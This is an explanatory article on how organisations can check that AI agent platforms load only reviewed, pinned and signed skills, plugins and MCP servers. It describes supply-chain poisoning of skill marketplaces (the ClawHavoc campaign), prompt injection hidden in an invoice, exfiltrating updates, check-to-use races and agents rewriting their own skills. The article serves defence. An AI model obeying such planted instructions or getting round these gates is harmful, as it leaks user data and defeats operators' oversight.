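# How to verify that an AI agent platform runs only approved components

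## What an agent platform runs, and what it means for a component to be approved

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act on a computer. The model chooses the next step, such as running a command or editing a file, and the platform carries it out and returns the result. Claude Code, OpenHands and Gemini CLI are examples used for programming. Most such platforms accept additions from outside, such as packaged instructions, scripts and connections to other services. A component is any addition or built-in tool that the agent can load or call in order to act. An organisation that reviews components and approves some of them may then want to know, or have to show a customer, that the platform runs only those.

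### One request, from prompt to result

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The platform sends the model that sentence along with standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. It cannot run them itself, so the runtime, the part of the platform that executes things, runs the command and returns output showing three failures. The model then requests two files to read, then an edit and another test run. Finally, it answers in plain text with no further request, which ends the loop. This example takes four turns, but a bigger job can chain dozens of calls.

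The platform can refuse a model's request before the runtime executes it. The gate is whatever makes that decision. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic says the model then typically tries a different approach, so even an agent without malicious intent may try every available route.

Using a package from outside the platform involves more steps, which *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls "retrieve-load-execute". The platform finds a package that matches the task, loads the package's text into the model's context (the text the model works from), and executes the package's code. At each step, what the platform uses can differ from what a reviewer saw. The platform may find a different package with the same name, load a copy that someone edited after the review, or execute a program that the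 package only points to.

### The kinds of component

Platforms use different terms. Claude Code's are a reasonable guide, and other products also use some of them, such as skills and MCP servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a shared standard for connecting models to tools).

| Component | What it is | What sets it off |
| - | - | - |
| Skill | A folder with an instruction file and often scripts | The model matches the skill to the task, or the user types its name |
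| Hook | A command or other action tied to an event, such as the start of a session | The event, whatever the model decides |
| Local MCP server | A program on the user's machine that offers tools | The model requests one of its tools |
| Remote MCP server | A program on someone else's machine that offers tools | The model requests one of its tools, over a network |
| Plugin | A package that can hold all of the above | A user or administrator installs and enables it |

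A skill loads in stages. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the platform reads the name and description of every skill at startup, the full instruction file once the agent activates the skill, and the scripts and reference files only when a task needs them. An unapproved skill's name and description can therefore reach the model before the agent activates it. The format also does not require a version, though skill authors can include one in the free-form metadata.

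The platform requests an MCP server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model selects a tool, and the platform sends the call to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) permits the list to change over time and says that a server which declares support for change notices "should" send them, which is weaker than "must". It also requires platforms to treat a server's own notes on how its tools behave as untrusted, unless the server is a trusted one. A local server typically serves one client and a remote server many, according to Model Context Protocol. When approving a local server, reviewers can hold a copy of the program, but for a remote one they usually have only the tool list and whatever the operator tells them.

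Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists skills, specialised sub-agents, hooks, MCP servers and background monitors among the things a single plugin may contain, and the MCP servers start automatically once a user enables the plugin. An approval that names only the plugin therefore covers parts that a hurried reviewer may never have opened. "Installed" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic separates three layers: the settings list the enabled plugins, the disk holds the copies that Claude Code has fetched, and the session loads plugins at startup or on a reload. Most inventories describe the settings, but the plugins that actually run are those loaded in the session.

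### Why plain-language instructions count

A skill's written instructions tell the agent what to do with its scripts, though reviewers used to ordinary software may study the scripts and only skim the instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) argues that packaging the two together removes the distinction between describing a capability and executing code, since an instruction file can direct the agent to a bundled script that downloads and runs something else. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) presents a scanner built on the same premise, that instructions and code jointly determine behavior, so a reviewer who reads only one can miss what the skill does.

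*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 844 skills that had an instruction file and that its scan had flagged for weaknesses in their code. In 81 of them (9.6%), the instructions told the agent to pass user or outside content to the weak script, which was 2.3 times the rate among unflagged skills. Because the sample includes only flagged skills, the 9.6% figure does not show how common the problem is across all skills. In those 81 cases, a review of the code alone would have missed the instructions that sent this content to the weak script.

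The effect of instructions also varies. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* describes a written rule such as "never edit this file" as "a request, not a guarantee", whereas a hook that blocks the edit enforces the rule. A white paper by the security vendor Noma Security, covered in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, says that defenders can log what goes into and comes out of an MCP call, and can see that a skill has loaded, but can only guess which later action the skill's text caused. Noma has an interest in making the problem look large, but the claim seems right, and it limits what verification can show. An outsider can establish exactly which text a platform loaded, but it is much harder to establish how the model interpreted it.

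### The claim, and four meanings of "approved"

The claim to verify is that the platform runs only approved components, each in its approved version and configuration. Let *R* be the set of all combinations of component, version and configuration that ran during some period, and *A* the set of combinations that reviewers had approved at the time. The claim is then that *R* is a subset of *A* (*R* ⊆ *A*).

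Approval should cover configuration because the same program can do very different things under different settings. Suppose reviewers approve a database server that opens a test copy of the customer records. If somebody then changes one path in its settings, the same program opens the live records, which nobody approved.

The claim also covers every run, so a single unapproved script disproves it, but ten thousand correct runs don't prove it because the next one may have used an unapproved component. The claim can be true even if the reviewers approved the wrong components.

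People who say that a platform "only runs approved components" may mean any of four things. The first is that someone reviewed the components. This describes work people have already done, and no later technical check can make up for a poor review. *Agenra* (2026) presents an agent permission system with a formally verified core. The system's monitor checks that an approval exists and has not already been used, "but not whether the reviewer judged correctly".

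Calling components "approved" may mean that they appear on a list, but a list doesn't block anything by itself. The names of settings can suggest restrictions that the settings don't impose. Anthropic explains that tools listed under the "allowed tools" option in Claude Code's developer kit run without asking the user, while unlisted tools "are still available but require permission". A separate option blocks tools. The similarly named field in the skill format is also a list of pre-approved tools, and Agent Skills marks it as experimental, with support that may vary between products.

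A stronger meaning is that the platform prevents everything else from running. Here a gate has to exist, and it has to refuse.

Or they may mean that there is evidence that nothing else ran. Prevention and evidence can each exist without the other. A gate may block every unapproved component but keep no records, so its owner cannot show that nothing else ran. A platform with no gate may have complete records from a month when its users happened to load only approved components. An auditor who asks for proof and receives a spreadsheet of approvals has evidence that components were listed, and perhaps reviewed, but not that the platform blocks unapproved ones or that none ran.

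### Digest, signature, pin and allowlist

For example, a company might approve a skill named "invoice-check", which consists of an instruction file and one script.

The reviewers first compute a digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function derives from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the bytes changes the digest. For a folder, they compute the digest of each file, list the file names and digests in a fixed order, and compute the digest of that list. Suppose the result begins with 9f2c.

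The publisher also supplies a digital signature, which it makes from the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. This establishes the skill's origin and integrity, but not that it is safe.

Next the company pins the skill by recording it as "invoice-check, 9f2c…" instead of "invoice-check, latest version". Finally it adds that record to an allowlist, and the gate blocks anything not on the list.

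Now the publisher releases an update that adds one sentence instructing the agent to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address. The version number in the metadata is unchanged. The name and stated version match the old record, and the signature is valid because the real publisher signed the update. Only the digest differs, so a gate that checks the digest would refuse the update until somebody had read the new sentence, while one that checks only the name or publisher would let it in.

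Pinning means that even harmless fixes need a new approval, but leaving components unpinned can be worse. According to Help Net Security, Noma points to MCP servers that are set to use the latest version and fetch new packages each time the agent loads. Skills are usually static files and mostly change only when somebody updates them by hand. Even pinning to a digest leaves some content unchecked, such as whatever a script downloads after it starts.

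The same ideas exist outside AI. Operating systems have long let administrators restrict programs by path, publisher or hash, as Microsoft's AppLocker has done since Windows 7. AppLocker can run in an audit mode that reports violations without stopping them, so the distinction between listing and preventing is also old.

### What a gate has to satisfy

The usual standard for a gate is the reference monitor, the central idea of *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). That report to the US Air Force dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share, where any of them might be hostile and able to write programs. Whenever a program tries to access another program, data or a device, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The idea applies to an agent platform with little change, with the agent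 in place of the program and the approved set in place of the list.

Anderson set three conditions, and gave a reason for each.

1. The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in every case.

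His example of failure is a Honeywell machine of the time, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. To read or write files, however, the program called on the operating system, which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine, and several successful break-in exercises had shown that it was not tamperproof.

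The same three conditions apply to agent platforms. Current designs put the monitor in the path of each tool call. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the call, computes the state that would follow, and then either lets the tool execute or blocks it and gives the agent the reason. *VIGIL* (2026) extends the idea from single actions to rules about whole sequences of them. But *Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor placed where the platform dispatches tool calls observes "only the actions an agent declares". Such a monitor could miss a script that another script starts, for example. *Kairos* places its monitor at the host's input and output instead.

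In Claude Code, the gate can be a hook, so anyone who can edit the hook's script can tamper with the gate. On size, *Agenra* keeps its decisions in a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but users must still trust the Python code that carries calls to the core.

Anderson also doubted that break-in tests could prove a system secure. He wrote that when testers fail to get in, the system's security state is unknown. If an agent platform refuses a test component, that shows one route is closed, but an auditor needs some further reason to believe that the others are closed.

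People disagree about where that reason should come from. Some hold that careful review and signing before admission are enough, because a platform that draws only on a vetted store has nothing else to run. Others hold that the platform must check each component when it runs, because what loads may no longer be what the reviewers saw. A third view is that the proof must come from outside the platform, because a platform with a faulty gate may also keep faulty records.

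## The view that review and signing before admission are enough

People who hold this view would control only what enters the platform. They argue that *R* ⊆ *A* holds without run-time checks if everything the agent can load comes from one store, the store contains only components that reviewers have approved, and installed copies never change. Review and signing are meant to ensure the second condition.

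### The case for checking once

Reviewing a component takes time, but anyone whose copy has the same digest can rely on the result. If a reviewer spends an eight-hour day on a skill that 5,000 people install, that works out to under six seconds per user, and few of those users would have read the scripts themselves. The check happens before installation, so it adds no delay to the agent's calls and cannot interrupt a task halfway. A reviewer can also use methods that would be too slow to run before every tool call, such as a test run of several minutes.

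Companies that sell curated catalogues make much the same case, which also helps them sell their products. Chainguard (2026) announced a catalogue of skills that it copies from public registries, checks against a set of rules, repairs with an AI agent and publishes with a record of the changes. Chainguard repeats the process when the original skill changes. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, compares skills to container images (packaged programs with everything they need to run), which became a supply-chain risk once many people relied on them. The announcement gives no figures on how many bad skills the process catches.

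NVIDIA, which publishes signed skills for its own software, argues that many registries can identify who uploaded a component, but far fewer let a developer verify the component itself after download. This is also a vendor's claim, but the largest attack on a skill marketplace so far supports the general point that somebody has to check components.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, reports in *ClawHavoc* that in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills, and the security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them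 from the campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of these skills looked useful and came with professional documentation. The instructions told the user to install another program first, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a later collection of real cases, found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%). The harmful program was often outside the package, so a digest of the package would have matched. A person reading the instructions might well have asked why a video summariser needed an unknown program.

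Estimates of the share of malicious skills depend heavily on the date and on which skills the researchers counted, but nobody disputes that hundreds got in. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 in a marketplace of just over 10,700, or under 8%. Antiy counted 1,184 in the marketplace's history, probably including many that ClawHub had already removed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for "roughly 20%" of the registry, which doesn't fit Koi's numbers. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious.

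Defenders of admission control see ClawHavoc as an example of what happens without it. Their argument is good, because Antiy traced all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts. One account had uploaded 677 of them, so blocking that publisher would have kept out more than half.

Skills written without malice can also be unsafe. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills. Proven malice is much rarer in broad samples, and a study that *SKILLLITE* describes confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether "approved" means free of malice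 or free of serious flaws, since the second standard would exclude far more skills.

### From submission to revocation

A full pipeline has seven steps, though few stores have all of them.

**Submission** establishes which account sent the component, but the account's history may not help much in deciding whether to trust it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces, and the median publisher had one listing in the sample. An internal store can do better by limiting who may publish, but administrators need to know which permissions allow publishing. In Posit's package manager, which companies use to host their own plugins, anyone with permission to write to a source can upload a plugin. For sources that mirror outside repositories, the same permission lets someone add any repository on the internet, and its contents go straight to every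 internal repository that subscribes to the source. Posit's *AI Agent Plugins* advises granting this permission as narrowly as any other right to publish.

ClawHub added an automated scan after ClawHavoc. OpenClaw says it packs each skill into an archive with fixed timestamps, so that the same files always give the same digest, and looks up that digest at VirusTotal, a service that pools results from many antivirus engines. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, it scans the files and a language model summarises what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, attaches a warning to those judged suspicious, and blocks those judged malicious. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw calls this "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in plain language don't trigger a virus signature.

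ClawHub later added a static analyser, which looks for dangerous patterns in code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers. A language model now weighs their results with VirusTotal's and issues the verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, and SkillSpector had flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills with a suspicious verdict.

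Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that the tools look for different risks. That seems plausible, but the study can't show which tool is more accurate, because the language model had been given the scanners' results before it reached its verdicts, and no person had checked those verdicts for the published data. A store can't reject everything that any scanner flags, because SkillSpector alone flagged 48.7% of the marketplace, according to OpenClaw. OpenClaw treats SkillSpector's findings as advice.

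A clean scan establishes that certain tools found nothing on a certain day.

**Human review** adds a judgement about whether the instructions, scripts and requested powers make sense together. At marketplace scale, people can read only what a machine selects. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a model that sends high-scoring skills to human reviewers, but the model scores only the instruction file, so another tool is needed to catch harmful behaviour that is only in a bundled script. Reviewers also spend much of their time on false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and people confirmed 400 as malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but left some of the skills its scanner had flagged unreviewed for lack of time.

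Koi, which sells security tools, says manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. Reviewing fifty is much easier, which is a reason for a company to prefer a small curated set to a filtered public marketplace.

The signature ties the review's outcome to exact bytes. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* prescribes scanning the complete folder, resolving or accepting the findings, writing a "skill card" that documents the skill, and only then signing. The signature covers every file in the folder, and strict verification fails if someone adds another file afterwards.

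The example command in NVIDIA's announcement includes an option that ignores unsigned files, so a folder with an extra script would still pass. NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict verification for production, which requires leaving out that option. The documentation also has users download the certificate used to check signatures from the same code repository that hosts the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate, so an organisation should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

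**Publication** gives the component a fixed place from which everyone can fetch it. JFrog claims in *Agent Plugins Repositories* that its store guarantees immutability and provenance. Posit says its package manager does not vet, sign or sandbox plugins, and that "Immutability is not a safety check". A store can also publish more than its reviewers intended. When Posit's package manager mirrors a repository that has a top-level folder of skills and no plugin manifest, it publishes every skill in that folder. Reviewers who want only one of those skills need to inspect the whole repository before subscribing.

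**Pinned installation** establishes that the copy a user fetched is the approved one, but not that it stays unchanged afterwards. Microsoft pins each plugin installed from its Azure SRE Agent marketplace to one git commit, an exact recorded state of the source files, so updates are always explicit. Posit offers dated snapshots of the whole store. Pinning to a version number is weaker, because an administrator can delete a version and upload different content under the same number.

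A store can only partly revoke an approval, because deleting a skill prevents new downloads but leaves existing copies on users' machines. During ClawHub's clean-up, Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one uploader still accessible, with 14,285 downloads between them. By then, OpenClaw had added a rule that hides any skill once three different users report it, but this depends on users noticing a problem.

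Pinning makes revocation harder. Posit's older snapshots are reliable for users who want old content because they continue to serve a plugin after an administrator deletes it from the current store. To withdraw an approval, a company therefore has to move its users to a newer snapshot and uninstall existing copies.

### Provenance and keyless signing

Reviewers of an MCP server often read its source code, while users run a package that somebody built from it. A provenance record links the package to the source code. The common format for these records comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, an in-toto statement has three parts: one or more subjects, which are the files the claim is about, with their digests; a predicate type, which indicates the kind of claim; and a predicate, which is the claim itself.

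SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format for claims about builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), which proposes a store of modules that people certify, a SLSA record includes the identity of the build service, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and the digests of the dependencies. For the "invoice-check" skill, the subject would be the folder whose digest begins with 9f2c, and the predicate would contain the service that packaged it and the source it was packaged from. The record would be less informative for this skill than for an MCP server with many dependencies, because packaging a skill may involve little more than copying text files.

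Somebody still has to sign the statement, and a long-lived private key can leak. Sigstore avoids the need for one. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* explains how this works for an agent card, a file that describes an agent. An automated build job proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. The job signs the card together with its SLSA data, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the job discards the private key. This is called "keyless" signing because the publisher has no key to look after, although the job uses one briefly.

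*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory of agents in which the user's software fetches a record and its signature, checks that the certificate belongs to the expected publisher, verifies the signature over the record's digest, and obtains proof from the log that it contains the entry. The design keeps signatures separate from the record, so a publisher, an auditor and an evaluator can each sign the same digest. A platform could therefore require the auditor's signature for approval instead of accepting the publisher's alone.

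Signatures and SLSA build records don't establish how a component reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed artifact to two registries, the signatures are identical. SLSA's record ends with the build. A company that allows only components from its internal store therefore can't use either record to verify that a component came from there, and needs to control where its platforms fetch components.

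Adoption is also at an early stage. Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as proposed and not yet implemented in May 2026, and NVIDIA calls its own signing an experiment. According to its makers, *SkillLedger*, a small open-source tool, offers signed skills with SLSA Level 3 provenance and a public log. For MCP servers, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish a signed document at a fixed web address for the platform to check before admitting the server. Today's public servers don't publish such documents, so under the proposal an organisation starts by signing its own manifest for each server it accepts.

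### Vetting by running the skill

Scanning has improved on ClawHub's original policy, but malicious skills still get through. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already claimed to run security checks. Part of the reason may be that some scanners only read files. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, tested eight scanners with 1,613 real malicious skills and found that scanners of this kind miss most skills that an attacker has disguised.

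The researchers, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built an alternative called SkillDetonate. It gives the skill to an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful actions can do no damage, and records what happens at the operating-system level. When the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as one holding a password, SkillDetonate replaces the secret with a harmless marker and tracks the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text. It reports the skill if the marker goes to an outside address that isn't on the allowlist. It also reports programs from untrusted sources and writes outside permitted folders. It bases its verdict on these recorded effects, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

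On a synthetic benchmark, SkillDetonate detected 97% of the malicious samples and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Without the marker, it wrongly flagged 16%, because a harmless skill may also read a password and use the network. On 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*, it detected an average of 87%. Ji and colleagues had left out 81 others that they could not reproduce in their sandbox.

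These are good results, but the 2% figure represents only three false alarms among the benchmark's 150 harmless samples. Even if that rate holds elsewhere, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are. If 0.16% of the skills in a marketplace of 100,000 were malicious, as in the survey of 98,380, SkillDetonate would catch about 139 of the 160 malicious skills at the measured rates. It would also flag about 2,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be correct. If 8% were malicious, close to Koi's count for ClawHub in February 2026, nearly four in five alarms would be correct. In either case, people would have to check which alarms were correct.

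Each test takes about 153 seconds, so a company could test fifty skills in a little over two hours and would need to retest a skill only when it changes. A static scan is several times faster and sometimes catches more. On the real skills in their undisguised form, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% and SkillDetonate caught 87.6%. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a fast first filter but would not rely on it to decide what to trust.

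Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed did nothing harmful during the test because the agent read their instructions but did not follow them. Another model might follow them in use, so reviewers should test with the model that the platform will run. Other missed skills needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran out of time. A skill might also hide harmful behaviour when it detects that it is being tested. Ji and colleagues suggest repeated runs with varied prompts and more realistic environments, but accept that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour.

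### What a signature proves

Critics object that a signature proves who endorsed a component, not how it behaves. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) makes this point about MCP servers whose publisher signs every release. The signature covers any hidden routine or compromised dependency along with the rest of the code. The danger is considerable because a local server usually runs for the whole session and receives the inputs of every call it serves. Tests before deployment may miss a hidden routine that stays inactive until later.

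Defenders of this view accept that signing "does not prove a skill is safe", as NVIDIA's own documentation states. They reply that review has to judge the skill's behaviour, and the signature then lets users check that they have the skill that was reviewed. Without a signature or a trusted digest, users can't tell whether the folder they downloaded is the same as the one the reviewer approved.

The reply works if the reviewers sign the release, or if someone else signs it only after they approve it. It fails if the publisher signs a release that nobody else has read, such as the "invoice-check" update that sent invoices to an outside address. An auditor should therefore ask whose signature the platform requires and what that person or system did before signing.

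The quality of the review is harder to establish. Reviewers are more likely to judge correctly if they refuse components that are difficult to assess. A rule against skills that ask for a separate, unpinned download would have excluded the 86.3% of cases in *MalSkillBench* that used a fake prerequisite, though attackers would adapt and some honest authors would have to repackage their work. No such rule guarantees good behaviour, but *R* ⊆ *A* requires only that components be approved, and a digest signed by a reviewer is strong evidence of approval when the component is installed.

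The deduction also requires that nothing enters from outside the store and that installed copies never change. Neither a review nor a signature enforces those conditions. Ji and colleagues recommend recording a digest at scan time and checking it before each run, even though this would break skills that update themselves.

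## The view that the platform must check at the moment of running

People who hold this view want the runtime to check each component just before the agent uses it, because that is the last chance to block an unapproved one.

### The case for a gate in the runtime

Admission control covers only components that come through the store. A developer may instead copy a skill folder from a colleague, or open a project whose files include a plugin. The agent can also write, register and use a skill that no reviewer has seen. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, counts such self-generated skills as a separate threat, whether they result from a model's error or from hostile text that the agent has read. A gate in the runtime checks each component before it runs, however it arrived.

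A check at run time can also use information that reviewers lacked. Someone who approves a skill in March can't know that its publisher's key will leak in June, or which folder a user will point the skill at. When the skill runs, the platform can look up the current list of revoked approvals and inspect the actual settings and arguments.

Without a gate, the platform relies on the model to follow written rules. Microsoft tested this with 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67% when safety instructions in the prompt were the only protection. This is an internal figure from a company presenting its own control layer, and other models would score differently. If the gate is an ordinary program that compares two digests, a prompt can't change its result, and the check takes a fraction of a second for a typical skill folder.

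### The load check

The gate goes through these steps whenever the model, a user or an event calls a component. If any step produces an error, the gate refuses to run the component.

1. Resolve the request to exactly one component. If two folders each contain a skill named "invoice-check", the gate refuses or applies a fixed rule, and doesn't leave the choice to the model.
2. Copy the component's files and configuration to a place where neither the agent nor other programs can change them, and compute the digest of the copy.
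3. Look for this combination of component, digest and configuration in the approved set, and refuse if it isn't there.
4. Check a recent revocation list to make sure that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
5. Compare the version number with the highest one the platform has already accepted for this component, and refuse anything older.
6. Record the decision, the digest, the time and the reason.
7. Execute the copy made in step 2.

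Step 5 deals with old versions that reviewers once approved and later replaced because of a flaw. Such a version still has a valid digest and signature, and it passes step 4 if nobody revoked it. A company that wants to go back to older content can publish it under a new, higher version number. The platform logs each component before running it, so that a crash can't leave a run unrecorded.

The copy prevents the script from changing between the check and the run. Suppose the gate instead computes the digest of "invoice-check" on disk, finds the approved value 9f2c, and lets the runtime run the script from that location. The runtime then opens the file again. If another program, or the agent using its own editing tool, has replaced the script in between, the platform runs the new script while the log shows 9f2c. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Checking again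 just before execution shortens the interval in which the script can be replaced, but only running the checked bytes removes it.

The gap can last minutes if a person has to approve the run. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how the platform ties approval of a command on the user's machine to the working folder, the exact arguments, the program's path where applicable and, for a script, one file. If the file changes after the approval, OpenClaw won't run it. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't create the approval. The document calls this "best-effort" because OpenClaw doesn't model every way an interpreter can load further code.

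The gap can be even longer for skills, because a task may not need a skill's scripts until an hour after the platform loaded the instructions. The protected copy therefore has to last for the whole session. With a remote MCP server, the gate can compute a digest only of the tool list it receives.

### The call check

The load check determines which components may run, and the call check limits what the agent can do with them. Each component's manifest lists the powers the component needs, such as reading one folder or contacting one server, and reviewers approve these along with the files. When the agent requests an action, the gate translates the request into a power and a target, such as "read" and one invoice file, and checks whether a listed power covers both. If none does, the gate refuses the request or refers it to a person.

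The translation is harder than the comparison because, as *VIGIL* points out, the same file read can arrive as a shell command, a call to a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. A gate that recognises only one of these forms would miss the others.

The call check also directly supports *R* ⊆ *A*, because an approved skill can start another program. If the manifest must declare the power to start programs, the gate can block an unreviewed script even when an approved skill tries to start it.

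### Metere's manifest and its seven loading steps

Metere works out both checks in detail, drawing on enclawed, an open-source framework for securing an AI assistant. The central idea is that a skill is untrusted code until someone verifies it, and that a signature doesn't count as verification. Each skill consists of a manifest, its content, and a signature over both. The manifest has five mandatory fields, filled in here for "invoice-check".

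| Field | Meaning | Value for "invoice-check" |
| - | - | - |
| Label | How sensitive the skill is, and for which groups | Internal, finance |
| Capabilities | Every power that the skill intends to use | Read the invoice folder; write reports that the platform can undo; run its own script; post to the accounts channel |
| Signer | The key that signed it | Finance review team |
| Version | A whole number that may only rise | 7 |
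| Verification | How far someone has checked its behaviour | DECLARED |

The powers come from a short fixed vocabulary: network access to a named host, reading files, writes the platform can undo, writes it can't undo, calling a named tool, starting a program, posting to an outside channel, making a payment and changing a database's structure. A platform can extend the list, but it rejects any manifest that uses a term outside its list.

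Loading takes place at startup, before the platform reads any outside input. A failure at any step stops the load and leaves a record.

1. Read the manifest, and reject it if it contains unknown fields or lacks a mandatory one.
2. Find the signer in the trust root, which is the operator's list of accepted keys.
3. Verify the signature over the exact bytes of the manifest and content.
4. Check that this signer may sign skills with this label.
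5. Check that the person operating the agent may use skills with this label.
6. Check that the signer has the authority to claim the stated verification level. A manifest that claims none counts as UNVERIFIED.
7. Register the declared powers and the level with the gate.

The platform then freezes the set of loaded skills. Anyone who wants to add one has to restart it.

Unlike the load check above, these steps rely on a trusted signer's signature instead of a list of approved digests. This works if every key in the trust root belongs to someone whose signature means approval. If the company also adds a vendor's key, the platform will load whatever the vendor signs within its clearance, though at the UNVERIFIED level and under close supervision. A company that wants *R* ⊆ *A* should therefore add a rule that refuses UNVERIFIED skills.

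The manifest's definition includes the version rule, but the seven steps don't, so an implementer has to remember to add it. Revocation is also incomplete. The platform locks the trust root at startup, and Metere lists as an open problem how to remove skills whose signer loses trust during a session. Frequent restarts would limit how long such skills stay loaded.

### Four verification levels, and when a person decides

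The gate treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. An action is reversible if the platform can restore the earlier state by itself, as with a file write that it holds in memory until confirmation. Sending an email is irreversible. The platform doesn't have to work this out from the command, because it counts an action as reversible only if it routes the action through its own undo mechanism.

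| Level | What it requires | When the gate turns to a person |
| - | - | - |
| UNVERIFIED | Nothing; this is the default | For every irreversible action |
| DECLARED | An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared powers | For irreversible actions outside those powers |
| TESTED | The skill has also passed trials with agents set up to be destructive | As for DECLARED |
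| FORMAL | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its powers | As for DECLARED |

DECLARED and TESTED skills lead to the same number of prompts, but for a TESTED skill the platform also compares its log with the actual changes during the session and stops if they disagree.

The operator can leave the decision to a person, a fixed policy file that the model can't reach, a remote service, or a rule that denies everything. A policy file helps auditors because two operators with the same file will make the same decisions on the same requests, and anyone can replay the decisions. If a person is responsible for the decision and doesn't answer in time, the default is to deny the request.

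Metere described FORMAL as an aspiration in May 2026. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sets out how it might work. The skill arrives with its proofs, but the runtime treats them as a cache and runs the checks again. It analyses the scripts to see which effects they can have, and checks that the declared powers cover all those effects. If a proof fails, the runtime lowers the skill to DECLARED and logs the reason. The platform would not need to trust whoever produced the proof, but the runtime would have to contain a lot of verification software, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's demand for a small mechanism.

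### One skill through the gate

Suppose the platform starts with version 7 of "invoice-check", and an accountant who is cleared for internal finance material asks for this month's check. The skill has passed all seven steps. The agent reads forty invoices, runs the skill's script and writes a report, which the platform can still undo. The agent then posts a summary to the accounts channel. Posting is irreversible but declared, so the gate approves it without a prompt and logs the request, the decision and the result.

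One invoice contains hidden text instructing the agent to send supplier bank details to an outside server. The skill's manifest doesn't declare access to that server. Metere's paper describes two different responses. In its section on powers, the gate denies anything undeclared, but in its section on the gate, the request goes to the usual decision-maker, who may be a person. Denial is better for a company that wants to hold components to their approved configuration, because reviewers have already decided what the skill needs.

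The agent might then try to change the skill's script. Metere's design forbids any change to a loaded skill during a session, so it treats an attempt to edit the files as an irreversible action. The attempt goes to the decision-maker, and the decision is logged with the digests from before and after. Even if a person approves the edit, the edited skill counts as a new one and needs verification before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could load a verified skill and rewrite it under the same name. The rule covers only changes by the agent, so a platform that reads scripts from disk as needed should still keep a protected copy in case another program changes them.

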